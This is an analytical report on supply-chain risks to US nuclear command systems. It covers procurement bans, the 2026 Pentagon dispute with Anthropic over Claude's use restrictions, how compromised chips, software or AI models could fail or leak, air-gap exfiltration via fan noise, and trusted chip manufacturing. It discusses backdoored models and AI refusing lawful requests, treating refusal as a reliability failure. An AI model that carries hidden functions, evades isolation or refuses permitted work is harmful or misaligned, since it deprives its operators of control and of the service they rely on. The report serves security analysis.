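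Wolff said early experiments with AI in vetting had been promising, but took the case as a reason to keep human experts involved. The case also suggests that agencies need to share what they find. The energy secretary must warn other agencies at similar risk after using the enhanced authority, but that law doesn't require a warning after a quiet decision to stop buying from a supplier.

### Counterfeits, Chinese chips and foreign models

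Some rules apply without a separate decision about each supplier.

| Subject | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit parts | Larger defence contractors must have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronics | 6 May 2014 |
| Counterfeit parts | Defence contractors must buy electronic parts from the maker or its authorised dealers where possible, and take responsibility for parts from elsewhere | 2 August 2016 |
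| Telecoms equipment for nuclear missions | The Pentagon may not buy nuclear command or missile-warning systems that depend on equipment from Huawei or ZTE | 12 December 2018 |
| Telecoms equipment generally | Agencies may not buy equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, or, since August 2020, contract with companies that use it in important systems | 13 August 2019 |
| AI models | The Pentagon must exclude and remove models from DeepSeek and certain other developers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | January 2026 |
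| Chips | Agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, three Chinese chip makers | 23 December 2027 |

The rules on counterfeits deal with the long chains of dealers that the Senate inquiry exposed. Contractors also generally cannot charge the government for replacing counterfeits unless they had an approved detection system, bought from permitted sources and reported the problem promptly. Under that rule, taxpayers might not have paid for the THAAD repairs.

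The ban on telecoms equipment for nuclear missions is unusual in explicitly naming nuclear command. It covers only communications equipment, not chips or software in general.

The chip ban will be wider but will not require anyone to remove chips already installed. It covers chips from three named companies rather than all chips made in China, although officials can add other companies that they link to a hostile government. To comply, a contractor has to know who made each chip on each board, and a dealer who re-marks parts can falsify that information.

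The ban on AI models has a similar problem, because a contractor might adapt a model without knowing that its base weights came from a banned developer. The ban also does little to prevent an insider or intruder from planting a backdoor in an American model.

President Trump signed an order in July 2026 that could supply some of the missing information. *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains* (White House, 2026) calls for rules requiring contractors to vet all their suppliers and give the Pentagon a full list of parts, equipment and software, traced back to raw materials. Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise contractors, note that most of these duties will not apply until officials write them into regulations or contracts.

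Meanwhile, Congress has been loosening the rules for commercial goods. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that the latest defence act limits the clauses that contractors must pass down to subcontractors when the Pentagon buys commercial products and services. Fewer clauses make it easier for ordinary technology companies to sell to the military, but could make it harder to trace what they sell.

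### The dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used two of these powers against Anthropic, an American company that nobody had accused of working for a foreign state. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon had a version for national security work, Claude Gov, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first it did not treat those terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

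In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei did not, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop them.

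According to a defence official cited by The Washington Post, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The scenario was hypothetical and concerned interception, not the command chain, and there is no public evidence that Claude was part of NC3. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which explains why the Pentagon objected to negotiating permissions.

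On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. He made formal determinations on 3 March under both the Pentagon authority and the single-agency power. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

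### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the determinations in separate courts because different laws governed them. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on almost all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in 10 U.S.C. 3252.

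By then, the government had backed away from a claim its original assessment relied on, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was distrust of the company, and the court thought even this was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or with a message from the Pentagon after the ban that a deal was "very close".

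The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other determination while the case continued, citing the risk of interfering with military decisions during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the determination two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The majority cited an instance in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's alleged statement that a possible operation would break its terms.

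Neither piece of evidence is strong. The agency in the first case was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, Amodei had said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that, regardless of either incident, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

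The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the legally required notice procedure but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

The California injunction therefore blocks one designation while the other remains in force. Lawyers give contractors different advice. Mondaq says a contractor need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer directs it in writing to do so, while National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises treating the remaining designation as an active requirement.

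On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

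### Whether refusing a use is a supply-chain risk

The best argument for the Pentagon is about reliability. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. Choosing a different model may not be enough, because contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. Unlike a decision not to renew Anthropic's own contract, the exclusion powers cover those products.

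Anthropic argues that the law was not written for this kind of disagreement. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions on Claude Gov by technical means or see how the Pentagon was using it. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

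Anthropic has the better argument under the Pentagon authority. That law concerns an adversary who sabotages or otherwise subverts a system. Anthropic stated its limits openly before the Pentagon signed, and the Pentagon could have refused them. Even the D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute the California court's view that this law requires a bad motive.

The single-agency power is a closer question, because it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. The majority concluded that the person need not be hostile. But those words describe only who may create the risk, and the law separately lists what that person might do, which is to sabotage the technology, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the technology. If the last phrase covers only acts like sabotage and malicious tampering, an open refusal does not fit, which supports the dissenting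 judge, Karen Henderson. If it has its ordinary broad meaning, training a model to refuse some requests might count. That reading is hard to limit, since every AI developer decides how its model behaves and most software licences restrict some uses.

If a planning tool in a nuclear command system refuses a request during an attack, it has failed its users, whether the cause is sabotage, a programming mistake or a policy its maker announced years earlier. The buyer can deal with an announced limit before delivery by testing for refusals, keeping a fallback or choosing another product, without having to prove sabotage. A contract that permits all lawful uses would not be enough, because signing it does not retrain the model, which might still refuse a lawful request.

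## How one compromised component could affect the whole command system

In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) list three ways a bad computer chip can harm its users. The chip may stop working or work badly, corrupt the data it handles, or send data to an outsider while appearing normal. Bad software and models can have the same effects. For example, a planning tool that refuses a lawful request has stopped doing its job. How far the damage spreads depends on the equipment and people between the component and a decision on nuclear use.

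### A function fails when people need it

A compromised component could disable a receiver, blank a display or slow a computer until its results arrive too late. The main protection is that nuclear command rarely depends on one machine. Crews can switch to another link, and Unal and Lewis note that some links are digital and others analogue.

In a 2010 accident, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the land-based force at the time. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, says the loss lasted an hour and blames a badly installed circuit card. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), say it lasted 45 minutes. The card failure did not affect the other 400 land-based missiles, the submarines or the bombers. The accident is direct evidence about nuclear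 command, though not of sabotage.

Backup links give less protection once an attack has begun. Unal and Lewis note that the United States has only a few mobile communication systems to fall back on if an enemy destroys the fixed ones. A faulty part in one of those mobile systems would matter far more after such an attack than in peacetime. Lin adds that nobody has ever tested the whole chain in real nuclear conditions. Isolating the network would not stop a hidden function set to activate on a particular date.

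### Information is wrong

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused American command posts to display a missile attack that did not exist. The chip was in the equipment that sent warning messages from NORAD to the other posts. Routine test messages on that link included a count of detected missiles, which should have been zero, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers then checked with the sensor sites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert.

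The chip came after the point where the system compares radar with infrared, so requiring the two kinds of sensor to agree did not keep the false numbers off the screens. The sensors still helped, because officers could check their readings. The warning was also less believable because different command posts showed different numbers. A saboteur would presumably try to make the numbers match. Unal and Lewis also warn that the two-sensor rule is "not infallible", since an attacker might interfere with the communications that carry the sensors' reports.

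Like the signature on a software update, authentication can confirm where a message came from but not whether its contents are correct. In 1980 the false numbers came from genuine NORAD equipment, and an authentication code added after the fault had corrupted the messages would have been valid. Authentication protects much better against a forged launch order. A compromised relay without the secret keys can delay or destroy an order, but it cannot forge one. Procedures add another check. According to Unal and Lewis, an American submarine that receives an order at an unexpected time must surface to confirm it, although surfacing makes the submarine easier to find.

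Human judgement was the last barrier in 1980, and it requires time and people who are willing to doubt the machine. Unal and Lewis warn of automation bias, the habit of believing a computer's output without question. Like Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, they want leaders to have longer to decide. The NTI's study group debated letting a president order a response that would take effect only after a delay of, say, ten hours, and perhaps only if the attack was confirmed. Supporters thought this would leave time to discover a false alarm. Critics feared that it would make a president more willing to give the order, and that an attempt to cancel it might fail.

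### Secrets leak

A component that leaks information may do no immediate harm, and its users may never notice the leak. It could reveal how ready forces are, what leaders are discussing in private, or the keys that authenticate messages. Stolen keys would make it easier to forge an order. Lin adds that leaders whose deliberations became known during a crisis might come under pressure to take a particular course of action.

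Isolation is more useful against data theft than against the other two effects, because the stolen data has to get out. One-way links also help. A typical one has only a transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so warning data can enter a command network but nothing can leave along that fibre.

Isolated computers can still leak data. In 2016 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote a program that sent data as sound by varying the speed of a computer's cooling fans, and they used a nearby phone to pick it up. The method carried at most 900 bits an hour. That is far too slow for a war plan, but at that rate a 256-bit key would take about 17 minutes, if someone had already put the program on the machine and a phone in the room. Unal and Lewis cite this work in arguing that states should stop relying on isolation. The work better supports adding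 other safeguards, such as a ban on phones, than connecting the computer. Equipment that has to transmit, such as a satellite terminal, needs those other safeguards anyway because it can't be fully isolated.

Finding an implant could itself be dangerous. Lin explains that spies and saboteurs get into a system by the same methods. A government that found a foreign implant in its command system during a crisis might not know whether it was meant for spying or sabotage, and could assume that an attack had begun.

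### Why two channels can fail together

Suppose an order can travel by either of two channels, and each fails once in every 1,000 times that someone needs it. The order is lost only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that both channels contain the same chip, and that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a fault in the chip that disables both. If *p* is the failure rate of each channel and *β* is the shared fraction, then

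P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. What engineers call common-mode failure therefore makes both channels fail about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as two independent channels would.

| Channels | Share of failures common to all | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1 in 1,000 |
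| Two | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Three | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third channel with the same chip has almost no benefit, and cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% helps much more. These figures are invented, and no public source gives a shared fraction for nuclear command.

The shared component may be software. Two radios from rival companies can use the same library, and many sensors can feed one program. Mishra and Reiner say that Pathfinder, for example, combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD. A fault in such a program could distort the picture operators see even if every sensor were working, unless they could also check the original feeds.

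An order needs only one working channel, but a formal alert needs two kinds of sensor to agree. This makes a false alarm less likely and a missed attack more likely. If each kind of sensor independently misses a real attack once in 1,000 times, at least one will miss it, preventing a formal alert, about twice in 1,000. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a state would be more likely to use a cyberattack to hide its own missiles than to make nonexistent ones appear. Even without a formal alert, officers could still see the data from the working sensor, and the United States has several sensors of each kind.

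### An adversary who chooses the moment

All these probabilities describe faults that occur at random, but an adversary can wait to trigger a fault until the system is needed. If the shared chip contained a hidden function, each channel could pass 100,000 tests, and both could then fail at that moment. The test record would be accurate but almost useless for predicting that failure.

The more important number is the chance that an adversary has compromised the shared chip and can set off the function at will. If that chance were 1%, the chance of losing both channels in an attack would be at least 1%, which is 100 times the common-mode figure and 10,000 times the independent one. Reliability tests cannot measure the chance of compromise, because it depends on the adversary's access, skill and intentions. Unal and Lewis accept that such probabilities are hard to quantify, and suggest that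 governments describe the threats, weaknesses and consequences in words instead.

The adversary is uncertain too, because it can seldom test the function on the real system and may not know whether technicians have since replaced the part. A state that planned a nuclear first strike would stake its survival on the function working in every channel that mattered.

A compromised part may therefore be more useful for creating doubt. Lin imagines a country that plants hidden functions in an opponent's nuclear delivery systems, reveals a few of them during a crisis and says there are many more. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think even a false claim could create this doubt if it were believable. The opponent would then have to work out which of its systems contained the suspect part, perhaps within hours.

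### Making the channels different

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend using a variety of components and suppliers, so that one failure cannot disable several systems. The components have to differ in the layers an attacker might exploit, since two brands of radio with the same processor share its faults. This variety is expensive, because a programme with two designs pays for development, testing, spares and training twice. For some parts, only one supplier exists.

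Separate teams can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an imaginary missile interceptor. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two programs from different companies may therefore fail together more often than their separate origins suggest.

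Using different suppliers protects a function that needs only one working channel, but it can make a secret harder to keep because a spy has more places to try. If either of two suppliers could leak the same secret, and each had a 1% chance of being compromised, using both would raise the chance of a leak to about 2%.

Different channels are more useful if someone compares them. Lin proposes running the old and new command systems side by side for an extended period and checking the new system's output against the old one's. He admits this would be expensive and awkward. The comparison also could not check functions the old system lacked.

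When two redundant channels disagree, the comparison shows that something is wrong but not which channel is wrong. In a warning system, people may have only minutes to settle the disagreement. Three channels can vote, but two that share a bad part will outvote the good one. The comparison device is common to every channel, so it needs more careful checking than any of them.

### Small guards for large programs

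Large programs are too complicated for anyone to check completely. Lin gives the example of the F-35, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs and needs at least 8 million lines of code. Designers can put a small, thoroughly checked component between a large program and anything important, so that a malicious program could do only what this guard allowed. The guard might accept only messages of a fixed length and format, and it might hold the keys that authenticate orders so that the large program never has them.

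A guard can check a message's form but not whether it is true. It would block a command hidden in a missile report but pass a correctly formatted report of a missile that did not exist. A guard that is too strict may reject a genuine order, which protects the "never" half of "always/never" but weakens the "always" half. A guard also needs a trustworthy chip of its own, and engineers have to recheck the guard whenever they add a type of message.

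Lin applies the same principle to the whole system. He wants designers to define the fewest functions that nuclear operations need and build a simple system that performs them before adding anything else. An independent backup could perform the same core functions if the main system were compromised. The core might leave out a bomber crew's ability to report damage or receive new targets in flight. Lin doubts that users would willingly give up functions they want, as this approach would require. The military services control the money, and most of their work is conventional.

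*Nuclear Weapons Must Be Safe from Cyber Threats*, by Erin Dumbacher of the NTI in The National Interest, also asks whether designers could use fewer digital components and separate nuclear systems from conventional ones. But Dumbacher counts at least 46 nuclear modernisation programmes, and the NTI estimates that nine in ten will add or upgrade digital components. Separating the systems would also sacrifice some advantages, because satellites that detect intercontinental missiles can also warn troops of shorter-range ones, as Lin notes.

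### Keeping a model's output advisory

In its 2025 statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM promises that AI will remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". If a model can only advise, an officer can reject bad advice caused by a hidden backdoor, but only if the officer has other evidence to judge it by. A model that sorted radar tracks might discard a real missile's track before anyone saw it, and officers would not know there was a decision to overrule. They would need access to the original data, and a simpler program with fixed rules could raise an alert independently of the model.

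Staff also have to be able to do the work without computers. Lin gives the example of planning the in-flight refuelling of bombers, which computers speed up but staff must still know how to do. Keeping that skill takes training time, and the manual method may be too slow in a crisis. If officers have two minutes and an AI model has been right in every exercise, they may treat its advice as a decision.

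### How serious experts think the risk is

Officials have generally sounded more confident than outside specialists. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer quote, the Pentagon said the command system "remains assured and effective" but acknowledged new dangers from adversaries' cyber weapons. According to Lin, many senior officers considered the cyber threat to the existing system "fairly minimal".

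Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such an assurance can apply only to the moment someone gives it. They put more weight on a 2013 study in which the Defense Science Board, a group that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that governments should assume nuclear systems "may already be compromised". This is a sensible rule for designers but not evidence of a compromise, and they acknowledge that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Big Hack's Nuclear Implications* later cited Bloomberg's server story in support of the same rule and noted the companies' denials. Because the story is unconfirmed, it adds little support.

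Unal and Lewis call the likelihood of attempted attacks on nuclear weapons systems "relatively high and increasing". Their main examples include reports that the United States had caused North Korean missile tests to fail, and the discovery of British, American and South Korean parts in the debris of a North Korean rocket. The foreign parts show that an outsider could have had access, but not that anyone used it. *Cyber Armageddon* (Unal 2018), published two months after the Chatham House paper, says that an attack on nuclear weapons systems requires "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and access to closed networks. The two judgments are compatible if many people attempt attacks but very few have a realistic chance of success.

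Lin, who was a member of the NTI's study group, agrees with the officers that the threat to the existing system is small. But he calls the risks across the nuclear enterprise "poorly understood" and expects modernisation to make many of them worse. The existing system relies on hardwired links between fixed points. Its replacement will use internet-style networking and share more data with conventional forces, and its greater complexity will give attackers more flaws to find. Lin also cites a GAO report on weapons under development. Testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools, and sometimes they could not examine a company's proprietary software. The report covered weapons in general, so it is weaker evidence about nuclear command.

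The officers and Lin disagree less than they first appear to, because the officers were judging the isolated system they had, while Lin is mainly concerned with the connected one that will replace it. The officers' view may remain reasonable if the new system keeps strong barriers between its parts, but too little is public about its design to tell whether it will.

### The floppy-disk system

Some officers have cited the equipment's age as a simpler reason for confidence. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), one of several systems that send Emergency Action Messages to nuclear forces, is a good test of that claim. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported that SACCS ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer introduced in 1976. The system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

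Defense One's *Nuclear arsenal finds security in 8-inch floppy disks* (2014) reports that Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missile force, said its old hardware and software and its lack of an internet connection provided solid security. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, as saying, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address."

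Rossi was right about an intruder who needs an internet connection, but a supply-chain attacker can work through a replacement chip, a repair or a software update, none of which requires an IP address. The 1980 NORAD chip failure did not require one either. Lin also thinks people overstate how much the command system's age protects it. Some of its equipment is fairly new, and is protected mainly because engineers connected it to the old hardwired links.

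The old system's simpler equipment is easier to understand, and Lin notes that operators have had decades to find and fix its faults, a record that no new system can match at first. But that record mainly concerns accidental faults, not sabotage.

Although SACCS used floppy disks, Insinna reports that young Air Force programmers constantly updated its software, particularly the screens that missile crews use. An attacker might therefore have tried to get in through recent code. In June 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage. The change probably made the system more reliable, but it probably also added a component that someone could compromise, because solid-state devices normally contain a controller chip with its own firmware.

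The old hardware also had supply problems. GAO warned in 2016 that spare parts were hard to find because they were obsolete. Buyers in that position may turn to brokers and risk getting counterfeits. Rossi's squadron avoided some purchases by repairing circuit boards under a microscope, which could take hours. It relied on civilian specialists, some with more than ten years' experience, because training airmen to the same standard would have taken years. A full replacement began in March 2016 and was due to be finished by 2020, according to The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks*. In October 2019 the Air Force was still looking for a replacement and would not discuss it.

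Old systems elsewhere in the government are often easier to attack. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies 11 critical old systems that need modernisation, at agencies such as the Treasury. Seven had known security weaknesses and four used unsupported hardware or software, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. SACCS also had problems with obsolete parts, but it was isolated. A modern replacement could stay isolated and use parts the Air Force can still buy from their makers.

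## Whether nuclear-only chips, software and models are feasible

A government that distrusts its suppliers could make components itself and use them only in its nuclear forces. The United States already does this for many warhead parts at the Kansas City plant, where it is adding about two million square feet of offices and factory space, according to NNSA (2026). Command systems are harder to supply this way because they need much more computing power, and most also serve conventional missions. A government can make simple chips and short programs largely by itself, but the fastest processors and largest AI models come from industries that no defence ministry has managed to copy.

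### The trusted foundries

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, opened its own chip plant in 1990 and hired the manufacturer National Semiconductor to run it. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes the Trusted Foundry Program, which the Pentagon and the NSA began in 2004. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other organisations' designs, and the Pentagon accredits a foundry as trusted after checking its staff and processes. IBM won a ten-year contract as the only supplier of the most advanced trusted chips.

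The programme later took in companies that design, package and test chips. By August 2014 it had 64 accredited suppliers, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak's (2015) testimony to Congress for GAO. Fifteen of them besides IBM could make chips, but contractors rarely used them because they lacked IBM's technology. Mak pointed out that the Pentagon had planned for malicious changes and leaks, but not for losing its only source of that technology.

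In July 2015 IBM finished transferring its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was Mubadala, which invests for the government of the United Arab Emirates. US regulators approved the sale, and the Pentagon moved the contract to the company's American arm. Mak told Congress that there was no near-term alternative. There is no public report of tampering under the new owner, but the sale showed that a trusted factory can come under foreign ownership without relocating, and that the customer may have little choice but to accept it.

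In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided to stop developing chip generations smaller than 12 nanometres. Each generation is named after a length that used to be the size of the smallest features but is now mostly a label. Other companies went on to make smaller generations, but the Pentagon had no accredited factory that could do so. It also still needed the older chips. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* reports that the contract was the third consecutive agreement of its kind. Blessing dates the contract to September 2023 and adds that in 2024 the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion to provide newer chips under a programme called Secure Enclave.

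### Checking chips from other factories

In May 2020 a senior Pentagon research official said that the trusted-foundry approach had failed and that the department would instead assume nothing it bought was safe and check everything. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) explains that a leading factory could not meet the Pentagon's security rules and still compete, because it needs specialists from all over the world. Commercial pressure had also left the accredited factories with increasingly obsolete technology.

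Under the new method, called quantifiable assurance, a programme would list the threats to each custom chip, choose countermeasures and justify the remaining risk. A group of Pentagon laboratories would then review the analysis. The department missed Congress's January 2021 deadline for new supply-chain standards. The NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand fast enough. In April 2022 a deputy under secretary objected that nobody could plan a transition to a method not yet proven to work. He had a good point, because many small changes can escape imaging and electrical tests.

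The Pentagon has since kept both approaches. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) tells officials to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise, officials can rely on test results and other evidence, or on a risk-based method approved by the head of their service or agency. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists new documents on custom chips from August 2026. These documents still require accredited suppliers unless a programme asks for a waiver, according to Rambus, a company that sells chip designs.

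A chip is easiest to verify when the government has designed or commissioned it, because inspectors then have the design file. Verification can therefore reduce the need to own a factory, but a government that relies on it still has to pay for its own designs.

### What Sandia can make

The closest thing to a nuclear-only chip factory is at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, a weapons laboratory that a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the NNSA. Its chips control the arming, fuzing and firing of warheads and have to work through the intense radiation of a nuclear war. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) calls Sandia the NNSA's only source of chips hardened to that level. In May 2025 Laura McGill, the laboratory's director, called it the only source in the country, according to Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025).

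In 2020 the plant made these chips with features of 350 nanometres, a size that commercial factories used in the mid-1990s. Making one type took more than 600 steps over about 26 weeks. The large feature size is partly deliberate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* (2023) explains that larger features suit analogue circuits, leak less current and better withstand heat, shock and radiation. Sandia staff told GAO that nobody had shown that the newest generations of chips could withstand the required level of radiation. The laboratory was then developing a 180-nanometre process, which should double the speed of its chips. *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* now lists both sizes.

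An AI accelerator is far beyond either process. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022 and is no longer the company's fastest, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Intel's first Pentium II, a 350-nanometre processor of 1997, had 7.5 million transistors on 203 square millimetres, or about 37,000 per square millimetre. At that density an H100 would need

80,000,000,000 / 37,000 ≈ 2.2 million square millimetres

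That is 2.2 square metres, or about 70 whole wafers of the size Sandia uses. The 180-nanometre process would cut this to about 18 wafers. A machine spread over so much silicon would be slow and use an enormous amount of power. Sandia's engineers can design chips for processes as advanced as 7 nanometres, but another manufacturer has to make them.

Even the older chips depend on outside suppliers. GAO notes that Sandia uses some of the same equipment and materials as commercial producers. Sandia switched to larger wafers because toolmakers were ending support for machines that handled the old size. It has also copied commercial designs. According to CPU Shack (2026), an online museum of processors, Sandia made a radiation-hardened version of an RCA processor for the Galileo space probe and began converting an Intel one in 1982. Copying a commercial design saves work and lets programmers keep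 familiar tools, but the copy will have any flaw in the original logic.

### What a small order costs

Much of a chip's cost is fixed, because the design, masks and testing cost about the same whether the factory makes a thousand chips or a million. If the fixed cost is *F*, the number of chips is *n* and each extra chip costs *c* to make, the average cost is

*F*/*n* + *c*

The table shows the first term. The top two rows use invented figures. The other two use costs that GAO reported and a production rate from *Rad-Hard Trusted Application Specific Integrated Circuits (ASICS)*, a Sandia summary that describes a plan to produce more than 25,000 hardened custom chips over ten years.

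| Example | Fixed cost | Number of chips | Fixed cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear order (invented) | $50 million | 2,000 | $25,000 |
| Commercial product (invented) | $50 million | 10 million | $5 |
| Sandia's 180-nanometre process and first programmable chip, spread over ten years | $170 million | 25,000 | $6,800 |
| New plant that Sandia proposed in 2012, spread over 25 years | $2.5 billion | 62,500 | $40,000 |

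The last two figures are too high because they attribute all the costs to custom chips, and the complex also makes other parts. In 2019 it delivered about 300,000 parts of 43 kinds. That is an average of about 7,000 of each kind, which is closer to the hypothetical nuclear order than to the commercial one. Its estimated budget for 2020 was $283 million, or about $940 for each part delivered in 2019, though some of the money paid for research.

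These prices are affordable for a nuclear command system, though not for a phone maker. The whole Sandia complex costs less than 2% of the roughly $15 billion a year that the Congressional Budget Office projects for American NC3. The NNSA still rejected the $2.5 billion plant, which would have taken 14 years to design and build. It considered sharing a new factory with the Pentagon and an intelligence agency, but they lost interest. In 2019 it decided to spend about $1 billion over 20 years to keep the existing plant running until 2040. The main building dates from 1988 and was designed to last 25 years.

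Mak put the initial cost of a modern chip factory at several billion dollars and the running costs at up to several billion more each year. No plausible number of nuclear command posts would justify that expense, so a government that wants modern chips has to share a factory with commercial customers.

Designers can also spread some of the fixed cost across their own chips. Sandia puts several designs on one set of masks and offers standard base chips that engineers finish by changing only the metal connections. It is also developing programmable chips that could serve several weapons, because the design cycle for custom warhead chips has historically lasted about ten years. All these savings come from making systems more alike, so an attacker has fewer designs to study.

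### Dividing a chip between factories

Split manufacturing is an attempt to use an advanced factory without revealing the chip's full design to it. A factory normally builds a chip's transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring on top. Here, a commercial factory makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and the wafers then go to a trusted factory for the upper layers, where the wires are thick enough for an older plant to make. An attacker in the commercial factory would see all the logic gates but not how they all connect, and would have trouble finding the right ones to alter.

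The missing connections are easier to guess than they might seem, because design software tends to place connected gates close together and point their wires towards each other. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri used these patterns to work out 96% of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. Designers can mislead an attacker by moving gates or rerouting wires, but this tends to make the chip larger or slower. The two factories also have to align their layers precisely, and may disagree about which of them spoiled a wafer. Hiding the wiring does not stop an attacker who only wants every transistor to wear out early.

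In a related method that is easier to manage, separate factories make complete small chips and a packaging company joins them into one device. A trusted plant can then make the sensitive chips, and a commercial plant can make the ones that do the fast arithmetic. The Pentagon awarded Intel Federal and Qorvo $172.7 million in 2020 to develop this kind of packaging, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General.

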